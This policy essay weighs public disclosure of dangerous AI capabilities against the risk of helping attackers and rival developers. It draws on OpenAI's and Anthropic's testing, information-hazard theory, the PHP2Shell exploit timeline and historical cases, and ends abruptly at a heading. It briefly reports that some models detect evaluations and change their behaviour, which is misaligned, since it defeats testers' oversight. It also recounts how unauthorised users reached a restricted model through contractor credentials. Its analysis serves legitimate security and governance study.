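# Announcing dangerous AI capabilities: the risk of informing attackers and the need for public accountability

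## What a dangerous-capability finding is and who can be told about it

A dangerous-capability finding is evidence that an AI model can cause severe harm, or substantially help someone cause it, for example through a cyberattack or the development of a weapon. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test for such abilities. When a company finds one, it has to decide whom to tell and how much. It can publish the finding, publish part of it and withhold the rest, or use a confidential channel, which means reporting it to a government body without publishing it.

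Until recently the choice was mostly hypothetical. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, said the company had no model at the highest danger level. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that level for Astra, an upcoming model, and on September 1 it confirmed the level in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic had faced a similar problem that April. According to Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026), the company let only a select group of technology and cybersecurity companies try its Claude Mythos Preview, but published an account of what the model could do.

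### From a test result to a finding

Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, writes in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that a skill, however impressive, becomes a dangerous capability only when it materially weakens a barrier between an actor and a harm. A state laboratory already has staff, money and materials, while a novice has almost nothing, so the same model can help one a great deal and the other hardly at all.

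A finding's meaning also depends on which obstacle the testers pick. In one study that Musheno cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the multi-stage lab work. The first result is alarming only if writing the protocol was what held people back. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review, found substantial uncertainty about how far such abilities raise real-world risk, according to Inside Privacy.

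Developers try to settle these arguments in advance by defining capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards when a model reaches it. OpenAI ties its thresholds to "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

The procedure starts with automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI runs these tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best tools available, because a determined attacker would try to get the same conditions. It still treats the result as a lower bound, since somebody may later find a better way to draw the ability out. The scores go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, which can decide that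 the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for what OpenAI calls a deep dive. This can mean specialists playing the part of attackers, laboratory studies or tests by an outside evaluator. The panel weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. The finding is therefore a judgment made by people who work for the company that wants to sell the model.

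OpenAI's framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity a model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against many hardened critical systems in real use, with no human intervention. A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and a hardened system is one that its owners have specially strengthened.
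- It can work out and carry through "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when someone gives it no more than a general goal.

The step from High to Critical is smaller than the names suggest. In a post on cyber resilience, OpenAI described High models as able to develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or meaningfully help with stealthy intrusions. Critical mostly adds breadth ("many" systems, "all" severities) and the ability to act without a human. The practical consequences differ more, because a High model needs safeguards before release, while a Critical one also needs them during development.

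OpenAI's tests of Astra show how a developer compares results with such wording. OpenAI reported that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures the ability to turn known flaws into working attacks. That score could not settle whether Astra met the threshold, because the threshold concerns unknown flaws and OpenAI worried that the model had seen the benchmark's answers in its training data. The company therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had come to light more recently, and it had experts test the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In these expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. This is strong evidence on autonomy and on unknown flaws. The evidence on "many" is weaker, because the post describes only one browser and one operating system, and a reader has to trust OpenAI that these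 are representative.

Companies can also bring in outsiders. OpenAI said in August that government agencies and selected AI safety organisations would test Astra's capabilities. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four evaluators, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company, though they focus more on the model's alignment, safeguards and monitoring than on its capabilities.

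A model that breaks into a hardened system has shown that it can, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that it can't, because the model may have lacked the right tools or recognised the test. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. This is one reason to act on a suspected capability before tests confirm it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI did this with Astra, extending its monitoring to all use of the model with tools once it thought a Critical level was possible.

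### Why this is unlike a software flaw

Under coordinated disclosure, the established practice in cybersecurity, the finder of a flaw first tells those who can fix it and tells the public later. This works because somebody can write a patch, and the patch provides a sensible date for publication.

Astra's tests produced a case of each kind. The model discovered and used two zero-day flaws, which OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers. They can patch the flaws, but the model's ability to find such flaws can't be patched in the same sense. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) points out that ordinary software flaws have clear remedies, whereas a problem in a machine-learning model may require retraining it, redesigning it or changing its purpose. OpenAI has similarly argued that security problems in its models are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".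 *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) quotes that line in a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies and takes it to mean that vendors ship products they cannot fully fix. A dangerous capability is an even harder case because the model is working as intended.

A developer also can't easily remove the dangerous ability. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks. Its security skill came with training in coding, reasoning and acting autonomously, which customers pay for. Defenders need the same skill to find the unknown flaws they have to repair. Developers instead restrict how it can be used. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two configurations, of which Fable 5.1 is open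 to everyone and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity.

A finding also concerns other developers. Unlike a flaw, which stays in one company's product until someone fixes it, an ability that one company's model has reached this year is likely to turn up in other models soon after. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for a US reporting system, notes that falling training costs make yesterday's most powerful model far cheaper to build today, so more people can build it, including careless and malicious ones. OpenAI wrote in its April 2026 cybersecurity plan that advanced cyber capability was unlikely to stay concentrated. In October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders have an advantage that they may lose.

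Without a patch, there is no obvious date when publication becomes safe. Waiting helps only if someone uses the time to reduce the danger, which depends on who has been told about the finding.

### Audiences and levels of content

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* divides those involved into finders, coordinators and defenders. Finders discover the capability, and they may be the developer, a contracted evaluator, a government tester or an independent researcher. A coordinator, preferably inside government, receives their reports and passes the serious ones to defenders, who can reduce the harm. For a cyber capability, the defenders might be the agency that protects power grids and water systems. For a biological one, they might include the companies that make DNA to order, which can screen their customers' requests. An independent finder may not reach a coordinator, since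 *FLARE-AI* (2026) reports that even experienced AI researchers have trouble working out where to report a flaw.

The audiences for disclosure fall into five overlapping groups: the public, defenders, outside evaluators, governments and other developers. A government agency may be both a defender and a regulator, and attackers and competitors can also read anything released to the public.

A developer can also give them different levels of detail. In a hypothetical case, a company tests an unreleased model on the systems that control heating, doors and lifts in large buildings, and the model breaks in. The company could report this finding in the following ways.

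| Level of content | How the invented finding reads |
|---|---|
| That a finding exists | "Our tests of an unreleased model turned up a capability that requires stronger safeguards." |
| Domain | "The capability is in cybersecurity and concerns the control systems of large buildings." |
| Severity | "The model reached our highest threshold. It succeeds against well-protected systems without human help." |
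| Evidence | "In 20 attempts on copies of systems now in use, the model took control 14 times. Two outside specialists watched five of the attempts." |
| Method | The flaws that the model used, the order of its steps, and the tools and instructions that the testers gave it. |

The first line gives almost nobody anything to act on. The second alerts both the owners of large buildings and burglars. The third is a verdict that readers must take on trust. The fourth is the first with enough detail for an outsider to challenge the finding, by asking whether the copies were realistic, what happened in the six failures, and why the specialists watched only five attempts. The fifth lets a competent reader repeat the attack. Evidence and method overlap, though. Naming the make of control system the model attacked would strengthen the evidence, but it would also shorten an attacker's search.

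A company that wanted outside scrutiny but feared misuse might share the finding like this:

| Audience | Existence | Domain | Severity | Evidence | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | Yes | Yes | Summary | No |
| Defenders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Flaws in their own systems |
| Outside evaluators | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in confidence |
| Governments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Where an agency needs it |
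| Other developers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Summary | No |

The rows for the public and for other developers match because anything a company publishes reaches both. The company sometimes has reason to tell other developers more in private, so that they can check their own models for the same ability. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, lists carefully defined risk thresholds among the things even competitors may benefit from sharing. If the company reports only through a confidential channel, the government row stays the same and the public row is blank.

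Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of its risk report on Mythos Preview. It gave them to its own technical staff and promised them to some external reviewers, whom it would ask whether the removals were appropriate. OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its tests, its results for each danger category and its reasons for releasing a model, but it reserves the right to redact or summarise, for instance to protect safety or intellectual property. Readers may have no way of telling which of these an omission protects.

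### System cards

Developers usually publish the public's share of a finding in the system card, a document released with a model that reports its abilities, test results and safeguards. Some developers call it a model card. The practice grew out of a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, which proposed that machine-learning models come with short documents stating their intended uses and measured performance. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, describes the cards as voluntary and notes that they often cite that paper.

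*System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* recounts that Meta introduced system cards for the public in 2022, including an early one on how Instagram ranks its feed. In *System Cards Go Hard*, Fakier suggests that the first system card for a generative model may have been OpenAI's for its image generator DALL-E 2, also in 2022. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic followed.

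System cards have since become long safety reports. With Astra, OpenAI published a seven-point summary, *Safety overview* (2026), for readers who would not open the full card. The full card includes a dated log of later changes (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic (2026) published a card for Mythos Preview although the general public could not use the model, so a system card no longer implies that the model is on sale.

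### The case for telling the public and the case against

Those who want findings made public argue that the developer designs, runs and interprets the tests, and also profits from the release. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer, for *We need to know what's happening with AI*, that the companies "kind of both do the homework and grade the homework". He wants them to disclose a capability close to the time they notice it, so that the public can prepare. As an example of the alternative, the article cites Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, when for weeks nobody outside the company could tell whether it had done any safety testing. Published evidence also lets other experts catch mistakes, including honest ones. On this view, telling only officials is no substitute for publication, because the public cannot judge their conduct either. Voters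 would not know if an agency received a warning and did nothing.

People who favor secrecy argue that defenders need time. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* argues that countermeasures can be in place before the harm occurs only if malicious actors don't know that the capability exists or can't get a model that has it. An announcement removes the first protection immediately. The second weakens as other developers catch up, and the announcement may speed them up by showing that the effort is worthwhile. The proposal would still let the information become public eventually, after defenders have had as long as possible to respond. A reader who replied to the *Transformer* article wrote that everyone wants accountability and early warning, but nobody has shown how to get them without also leaking sensitive information to rival laboratories and hostile states.

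## What an announcement tells attackers

How much an announcement helps an attacker depends on how detailed it is and on what the attacker already knew.

### What there is to learn

In *Information Hazards*, Nick Bostrom (2011) classifies information hazards, which he defines as risks that arise when true information spreads and causes harm or helps someone cause it. Several of his categories depend on the form of the information. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. The idea alone may be enough to guide a well-prepared reader.

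Some announcements give the public only an existence proof, which shows that something can be done but not how. Bostrom notes that even this can make others more likely to try to repeat the achievement and to succeed. If a gang is thinking of spending a year on an AI hacking project, an announcement that someone has already done it removes the risk that the project is impossible, though the gang may still not be good enough.

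An attention hazard arises when publicity points harmful actors to an option they had overlooked or undervalued, even if the information was already public. Prior publication is therefore only a partial defence of publishing something again. There are so many ways to do harm that an adversary looking for the best one has what Bostrom calls "a vast search task", and expert concern shortens it. The better defenders are at finding their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy.

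Secrecy can also attract attention, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A company that visibly hides something about a model therefore takes on some of the risk of announcing it.

The table below applies these terms to the invented model that broke into building control systems.

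| What an attacker learns | How it might appear in an announcement | Type of hazard | What the attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is possible | "A model took control of a building's systems." | Idea hazard (existence proof) | A capable model, a target and a method |
| It is worth attention | "This is the most serious risk we have found." | Attention hazard | The same |
| Which targets are weak | "Systems installed more than ten years ago did worst." | Attention or data hazard | A capable model and a method |
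| Where to get access | "Forty partner companies are now using the model." | Data hazard | A way into one of the partners, and a target |
| How to do it | The steps, tools and instructions | Data hazard | A target, and sometimes a model |

Announcements often mix specific findings with general lessons. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reports that Anthropic used Mythos to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. That flaw is of little use to an attacker once the maintainers have fixed it, but an attacker can also learn that old code with a good reputation can still contain serious flaws, and apply that lesson to other software. How long information stays useful to an attacker also varies. The owner of a weak system can repair it and a partner company can change its passwords, but attackers who have learned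 that something is possible will keep that knowledge.

### Who is reading

The same kind of information can be harmless to publish in one field and dangerous in another. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that the hazard depends partly on who might misuse it. Perfect knowledge of how to build a nuclear weapon helps only a state or a state-like group, whereas a single person could exploit a flaw in a bank's software.

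The risk of an announcement depends partly on how many bad actors there are and how skilled they are. If a developer expects only a few, all highly skilled, it can share easily discovered facts widely, because those actors probably know them already or soon will, and good actors benefit. If it expects many unskilled ones, publishing even an easily discovered fact is risky, since many of them would never have discovered it alone. Cyberattackers include both intelligence services, which do their own research, and a large number of people with a motive but modest skill.

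AI weakens this distinction. Lewis and colleagues warn that information is especially hazardous when it can substitute for another resource an attacker lacks. Unskilled readers of an announcement about a capable model learn that software can now supply the skill. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that AI makes attacks much easier for people with some technical background who used to get stuck or take too long.

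Another of their tests is to treat a dangerous project as a puzzle and ask how hard the published piece was to find. The hardest piece is the most hazardous to publish, and a piece matters less when many others are still missing. In biology the hardest piece is often tacit knowledge, practical skill that scientists rarely write down, so announcing that a model can answer questions about viruses may leave most of the puzzle unsolved. In cybersecurity a capable model may find several pieces by itself, leaving access to the model as the main missing piece.

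### A simple model of the harm

A short formula shows how these considerations combine. It is only an illustration, and all the numbers in it are invented.

Added harm = actors who did not already know × chance the news makes them try × chance they succeed with what they can reach × harm per success

Suppose that 10,000 people have a motive for a cyberattack and have never thought of using AI for it. A company announces that its unreleased model is very good at breaking into systems, and 1% of these people decide to try. They can't get the model, so they use weaker ones already on sale, and one attempt in a thousand succeeds. The announcement has caused 100 attempts and an expected 0.1 successes.

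If the model is already on sale, an announcement tells fewer people something new, because some users have discovered the capability. But people who learn of it from the announcement only need to open an account to use the model, so more of them try, and they have a better tool than if the model were unreleased.

| | Unreleased model | Publicly available model |
|---|---|---|
| Actors who did not already know | 10,000 | 6,000 |
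| Chance the news makes each one try | 1% | 5% |
| Chance each attempt succeeds | 0.1% | 2% |
| Expected extra successes | 0.1 | 6 |
| Harm per success | $10 million | $10 million |
| Added harm | $1 million | $60 million |

Attackers have a low but not zero chance of getting access to the unreleased model. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* notes that some older models can find many of the same flaws as Mythos, though more slowly and perhaps less well. Announcing an unreleased model may therefore lead people to look for flaws with a model that is already on sale.

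The announcement also helps defenders prevent harm. Suppose that this model and similar ones from other companies would do $400 million of damage over the next two years, and that the warning lets defenders prevent 5% of it, or $20 million, by repairing old systems sooner. For the unreleased model, the announcement then does far more good than harm, and it would break even if defenders prevented only 0.25% of the damage. For the public model, it does $40 million more harm than good, and defenders would have to prevent 15% of the damage for it to break even.

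A company whose model is already on sale can reduce the added harm by restricting access before the announcement. If the restriction cuts the chance of success from 2% to 0.2%, the added harm falls to $6 million and the announcement becomes worthwhile again. This assumes most of the $400 million would come from other companies' models, which the restriction doesn't affect.

The most dangerous readers are hard to see in the averages. Suppose the unreleased case also includes one well-funded group that had not considered AI. If the news gives it a 20% chance of trying, an attempt has a 10% chance of success, and a success would do $1 billion of damage, the group adds $20 million of expected harm. That is 20 times as much as the other 10,000 actors together, and it raises the total to $21 million, slightly more than the defenders save. If the group had already considered AI, as Lewis and colleagues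 would expect of a sophisticated actor, the announcement adds none of that $20 million. Whether an announcement does more harm than good can therefore depend on what one group already knew, which a company will rarely be able to check.

Lewis and colleagues think that uncertainty about a hazard usually calls for caution, because underestimating it has worse consequences than overestimating it. That is sensible advice about the $60 million, but it doesn't obviously favor silence. The $400 million is just as uncertain, and a company that underestimates it will leave defenders unprepared for something much worse than they expected.

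### Warnings that gave people the idea

The best-known evidence for attention hazards comes from al-Qaeda. A 1999 message from inside the group said that Western warnings had drawn its attention to biological weapons. Lewis and colleagues, relying on a 2002 *New Yorker* article by Lawrence Wright, also write that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin a biological weapons programme. They add that when the Geneva protocols publicly renounced biological weapons, Japan concluded that the Western powers thought such weapons were useful, and went on to develop them and use them in the Second World War.

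These cases are valuable because attackers rarely explain where an idea came from. They also show that a warning can give an attacker an idea without containing any instructions. But they are weak evidence of how often this happens. Historians notice the groups that acted on a warning but can't count those that read it and did nothing, so we can't use the cases to put a percentage on the second term of the formula. We also can't tell from them whether al-Qaeda would have come to biological weapons by itself a few years later. And they concern the decision to start a programme, which is still far from having a working weapon.

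An announcement about AI and hacking in 2026 also reaches people who have already heard a good deal about the subject. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's Claude Code to try to get into roughly 30 organisations before the company noticed. Such a group does not need an announcement to think of using AI. The attention hazard is likely to be larger for a capability that few people expect, such as the invented attack on lifts and heating, or for a biological one that specialists have discussed only among themselves.

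### What happens when a software flaw becomes public

Cybersecurity is the one field where researchers can count attacks before and after disclosure. In 2012 Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş searched records from real computers for when attackers had started using flaws that were not yet public. They found that attacks became far more common after the flaws were disclosed.

Attackers can now react to an announcement within hours. WordPress, which many websites use to manage their content, issued an emergency fix on July 17, 2026 for a flaw that let anyone take over a standard installation without a password. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) reports that attackers were using the flaw about 90 minutes later, before most administrators had read the advisory. The fix itself helps attackers, because they can compare the old code with the new to see what changed.

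With WordPress the fix at least came first. In October 2026, word of two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language that runs about 70% of websites, leaked before the fixes were ready. The flaws let an attacker run malicious code on a server without logging in, and Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, counts them among the flaws that AI discovered. The PHP team scheduled its emergency update for 14:00 UTC on October 21. Security companies run decoy servers, which exist to attract and record attacks, and these give a partial timeline:

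| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About two years earlier | A small group of PHP maintainers already knew of the bug |
| October 17 | A decoy server run by Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws |
| October 20, 21:57 UTC | The security company OffSeq recorded its first attempt, about 16 hours before the fix |
| October 21, 14:00 UTC | The scheduled time for the fix |
| October 21, 16:21 UTC | OffSeq recorded the first of a second kind of attempt |
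| October 26 | Attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but nobody had reported mass exploitation |

The earliest entry comes from Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), and the Amazon report comes from Tsai's collection of reactions, *PHP2Shell* (2026). OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) covers the 48 hours from October 20 to 22, when the company's decoys received attempts from nine internet addresses. Four sent the type of request that began before the fix, and the other five sent the type that began just over two hours after it. The last entry comes from SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

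That headline seems to conflict with Arghire (2026), who wrote in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* on October 22 that "mass activity" had begun shortly after the fixes came out. The two claims are probably based on counts of different things. A decoy records attempts, and OffSeq points out that nobody could have broken into its decoys. Thousands of attempts may produce few successes, so counts like these are relevant to the second term of the formula but provide little information about the third.

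The leak only partly explains the early attacks. The attempt on October 17 came before public disclosure, so public news can't have caused it. The attacker may have had the leaked details or found the flaws independently. It seems clear that keeping quiet for longer would not have kept every attacker out.

It was also hard to keep people from discussing the flaw once they knew that a fix was coming. The announcement gave a date and a severity but no method of attack, and it set off a public search for the method. Tsai collects posts from the hours before the update in which well-meaning commentators suggested settings that site owners could switch off temporarily. Each suggestion was also a guess about where the flaw lay. When somebody asked whether one of these would be enough, the PHP developer Gina Peter Banyard replied that the only remedy was to update, adding "I sadly know too much."

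The same publicity mobilised defenders. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching around the world, and Irei reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Six weeks later, Irei asked whether the industry had overreacted. If there was no wave of break-ins, either the warning worked or the danger was smaller than people feared. Attack counts alone can't show which, because they include attacks that follow a warning but not those it prevents.

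### Why these figures say little about announcements of capability

The rise in attacks after a software flaw is disclosed can't be used to predict what happens when a company announces a dangerous model, because the two kinds of news give attackers different information. Attackers can learn from a published flaw, or the fix for it, where to look in a particular program. The targets are online and run the same code, and an attempt takes almost no effort. A statement that a model is good at finding flaws doesn't show where any flaw is. The attacker still has to get a capable model, choose a target and find a flaw in it, which could take months, and many who felt encouraged by the news will give up.

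A known software flaw also becomes less useful to attackers as sites install the fix, although Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. An AI capability becomes more useful to them as other companies release similar models, so a study that follows attacks for a few weeks after an announcement could find nothing even though most of the effect is still to come.

The apparent rise in attacks after a flaw is disclosed may partly come from better detection. Before disclosure, security companies often don't know what an attempt to exploit the flaw looks like, so early attacks go unrecorded unless somebody searches old data later. A bare statement that a capability exists gives them no pattern to search for, and an intruder who got the idea from a news story leaves the same traces as one who already had it.

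All this suggests that a bare announcement has a smaller immediate effect than publishing a flaw. Its total effect could still be as large or larger, because a lasting change in what attackers think is worth trying could matter more than a burst of attacks on one program.

### Announcing the danger and withholding the details

Scientists have tried to compromise by publishing a warning without the specifics. Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who used AI to search for new medicines, did this in 2022 when they announced that a drug-discovery model could propose toxic molecules. They wanted to alert other researchers who, like them, had given little thought to misuse, and to start a discussion of safeguards before someone with worse intentions made the same discovery.

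In Bostrom's terms, they avoided a data hazard but accepted an idea hazard and an attention hazard. How much protection this gave depends on how hard the missing part is to reconstruct. If a competent specialist could build a similar model from public tools, withholding one set of results mainly stops people who couldn't. Those people would also struggle to make the substance once they had a list of molecules. The warning reached the researchers who build and share such models and can restrict access to them. On this reasoning, the announcement helped defenders considerably more than attackers, but that conclusion isn't based on any measurement of what readers did.

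Partial secrecy can also do harm, as a case from 2013 shows. Researchers reported what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They got permission to publish without the genetic sequence, because no treatment existed and the sequence would have made the toxin easier to obtain. Lewis and colleagues observe that withholding it also severely limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories later received samples of the organism, their results contradicted the original findings, including the claim about antitoxins. Until then, an alarming claim was public and the people best placed to correct it lacked the means to do so. The same could happen with a frightening but vague statement about an AI model.

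Whether to publish depends on how much harm an attack could do. In 2001 Australian scientists working on pest control published the discovery that a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. Some people worried that smallpox could be modified in a similar way. The Australian government leaned towards publication because another team might otherwise create such a virus by accident, and some experts later credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs. Others thought that it should never have been published. Lewis and colleagues consider the toxin at worst a new weapon of terror, which favors at least limited disclosure, but a vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation. The last term in the formula is then so large that even a tiny chance of success matters, so the reasons for publishing must be stronger.

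Secrecy also works badly when it is imposed late. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist, described his work on making bird flu transmissible between mammals at a conference in September 2011. A US advisory board then recommended that the journals not publish the details, and a long international dispute followed. Lewis and colleagues warn that a loud argument over whether to release information draws attention to it and shows bad actors which approaches experts fear most. They suggest deciding whether to release the results before the work begins, where possible.

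### The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 seems at first to test directly whether publicity attracts intruders. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documents. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that the evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration.

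Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems. It had detected no breach beyond the vendor's environment, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*.

The timing suggests that publicity drew the group to the model. Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Gain Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that the group had tried several ways to get in since the announcement, though these attempts can't have lasted long if it succeeded the same day. A member said that they wanted to play with new models and didn't want to cause havoc. Tim Mackey of the security company Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing was "effectively a challenge", like a hacking contest in which getting to the model counts as winning. Calling a model too dangerous to release may well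 attract hobbyists of this sort.

But the group was looking for unreleased models before it heard of this announcement. The Next Web describes the group's chat channel as devoted to gathering intelligence about such models. The name Mythos was also already public. Twelve days before the announcement, Nolan revealed that Anthropic had left a draft blog post about the model in a publicly searchable store. The draft included the company's view that the model posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks.

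The group also had unusual means. One member worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models and had valid credentials. The group combined these with information from a data breach at Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with people to train their models, and guessed where the model was. Tom's Hardware traces the Mercor breach to a compromised software tool from another supplier. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the breach "didn't require a sophisticated attack".

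Weak access control therefore explains much more of this incident than publicity does. Even without the news, the group would have had a working login, a good idea of where to look and a habit of looking, so they might well have found the model a little later. If they had lacked credentials, the news would only have made them want to get in. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models. If true, this is strong evidence for the same conclusion, because no such public launch had drawn the group to those models. The announcement may have determined the day, because the group learned from it that the model was up and running.

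The group got in through an evaluation contractor, so it did not use the most obvious clue in the announcement either. Anthropic had named several of the companies that would receive the model, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so any attacker could learn where access existed.

The reports describe no cyberattacks by the group. Tom's Hardware reports that the group gave the model simple tasks, such as building websites, so that Anthropic would not notice. Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence for this guess, but it exposes a weak assumption in the formula, because an unreleased model is safer to announce only while outsiders can't reach it. If poor security raised the chance of success in the invented example from 0.1% to 1%, the added harm would rise from $1 million to $10 million, half of what the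 defenders save.

Giving defenders access makes this harder to control. Lindner estimated that thousands of people across about 40 companies probably had access to Mythos, and he thought a leak was nearly inevitable as a result. Each company that joins such a programme can repair its own systems sooner, but it also adds employees and contractors whose logins an attacker can steal.

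## What an announcement tells rival developers

A bare statement of success is more useful to a rival developer than to most attackers, because the rival already has the staff and computers to attempt the same thing. Knowing that the goal can be reached makes the spending easier to justify. It also narrows the search, since engineers can stop questioning the whole approach and look for what they have missed. The announcement also puts commercial pressure on the rival, because its customers and investors have read it.

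An announcement of success most affects developers that doubted the goal was achievable. In a hypothetical case, a company is considering a project that would cost $300 million and be worth $1 billion if it succeeded. Its managers see a 25% chance that current methods can reach the goal and, if they can, an 80% chance that their own team will manage it. The expected value is 0.25 × 0.8 × $1 billion, or $200 million, so they turn the project down. When a competitor announces success, the 25% becomes 100%, the expected value rises to $800 million, and they approve it. A company that had put the chance that current methods work at 90% would have gone ahead without the announcement. With these numbers, the announcement changes the decision only for companies that had put that chance below 37.5%.

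The rival's decision also depends on how much coming second is worth. If the first company takes most of the market and leaves a prize of $300 million, the expected value after the announcement is only $240 million, and the rival should stay out. A government that fears being the only one without a weapon will decide to develop one, because coming second is still valuable to it.

### The atomic bomb

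The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already about halfway to finding it. Werner Heisenberg, a leading figure in Germany's wartime uranium research, was one of ten German scientists in British custody at Farm Hall, near Cambridge, when they heard about the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6, 1945. Hidden microphones recorded their conversations. Heisenberg at first refused to believe the news, and his first estimate of the uranium required was far too high. About a week later he gave the others a lecture that explained the bomb broadly correctly. The news had contained few technical details, but he had learned from it that his earlier answer was wrong.

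On August 12, 1945, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the bomb project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The government meant it to inform citizens, who would have to decide on atomic policy, and to show the project's scientists what they could now discuss. The report left out the design of the bomb and much of the chemistry and metallurgy, but explained which methods of producing fissile material had worked. This was valuable to a rival, because the Americans had paid for several methods at once without knowing which would succeed. A Russian translation was in print by early 1946, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

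The announcement accounts for only part of that. The Soviet project had begun during the war, and its spies had supplied far more than Smyth published. The Soviet leadership already had good reason to think a bomb was possible, and Hiroshima mainly made building one a higher priority. Two weeks after the bombing, Stalin put the project under a special committee led by Lavrenty Beria, his secret police chief, with a claim on whatever labor and materials it needed.

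### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce disinformation and spam, so it withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It published a much smaller version of the model and a paper on the design. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November.

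Other developers built comparable models before then. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a model of the same size that cost about $50,000 in cloud computing to train. That month, OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. When it released the full model, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, respondents found the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the next-largest version.

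The lack of visible misuse doesn't settle whether the secrecy was pointless, because the model may never have been very dangerous, or the delay may have given people time to prepare. GPT-2 is also a poor test of whether merely showing that something is possible helps rivals, because the replicators had OpenAI's paper. They mostly learned from it that larger models worked better, since GPT-2 was largely a scaled-up version of a model that OpenAI had described eight months earlier. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares Anthropic's handling of Mythos with this episode and sees elements of a publicity stunt.

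### Christiano's case for sharing

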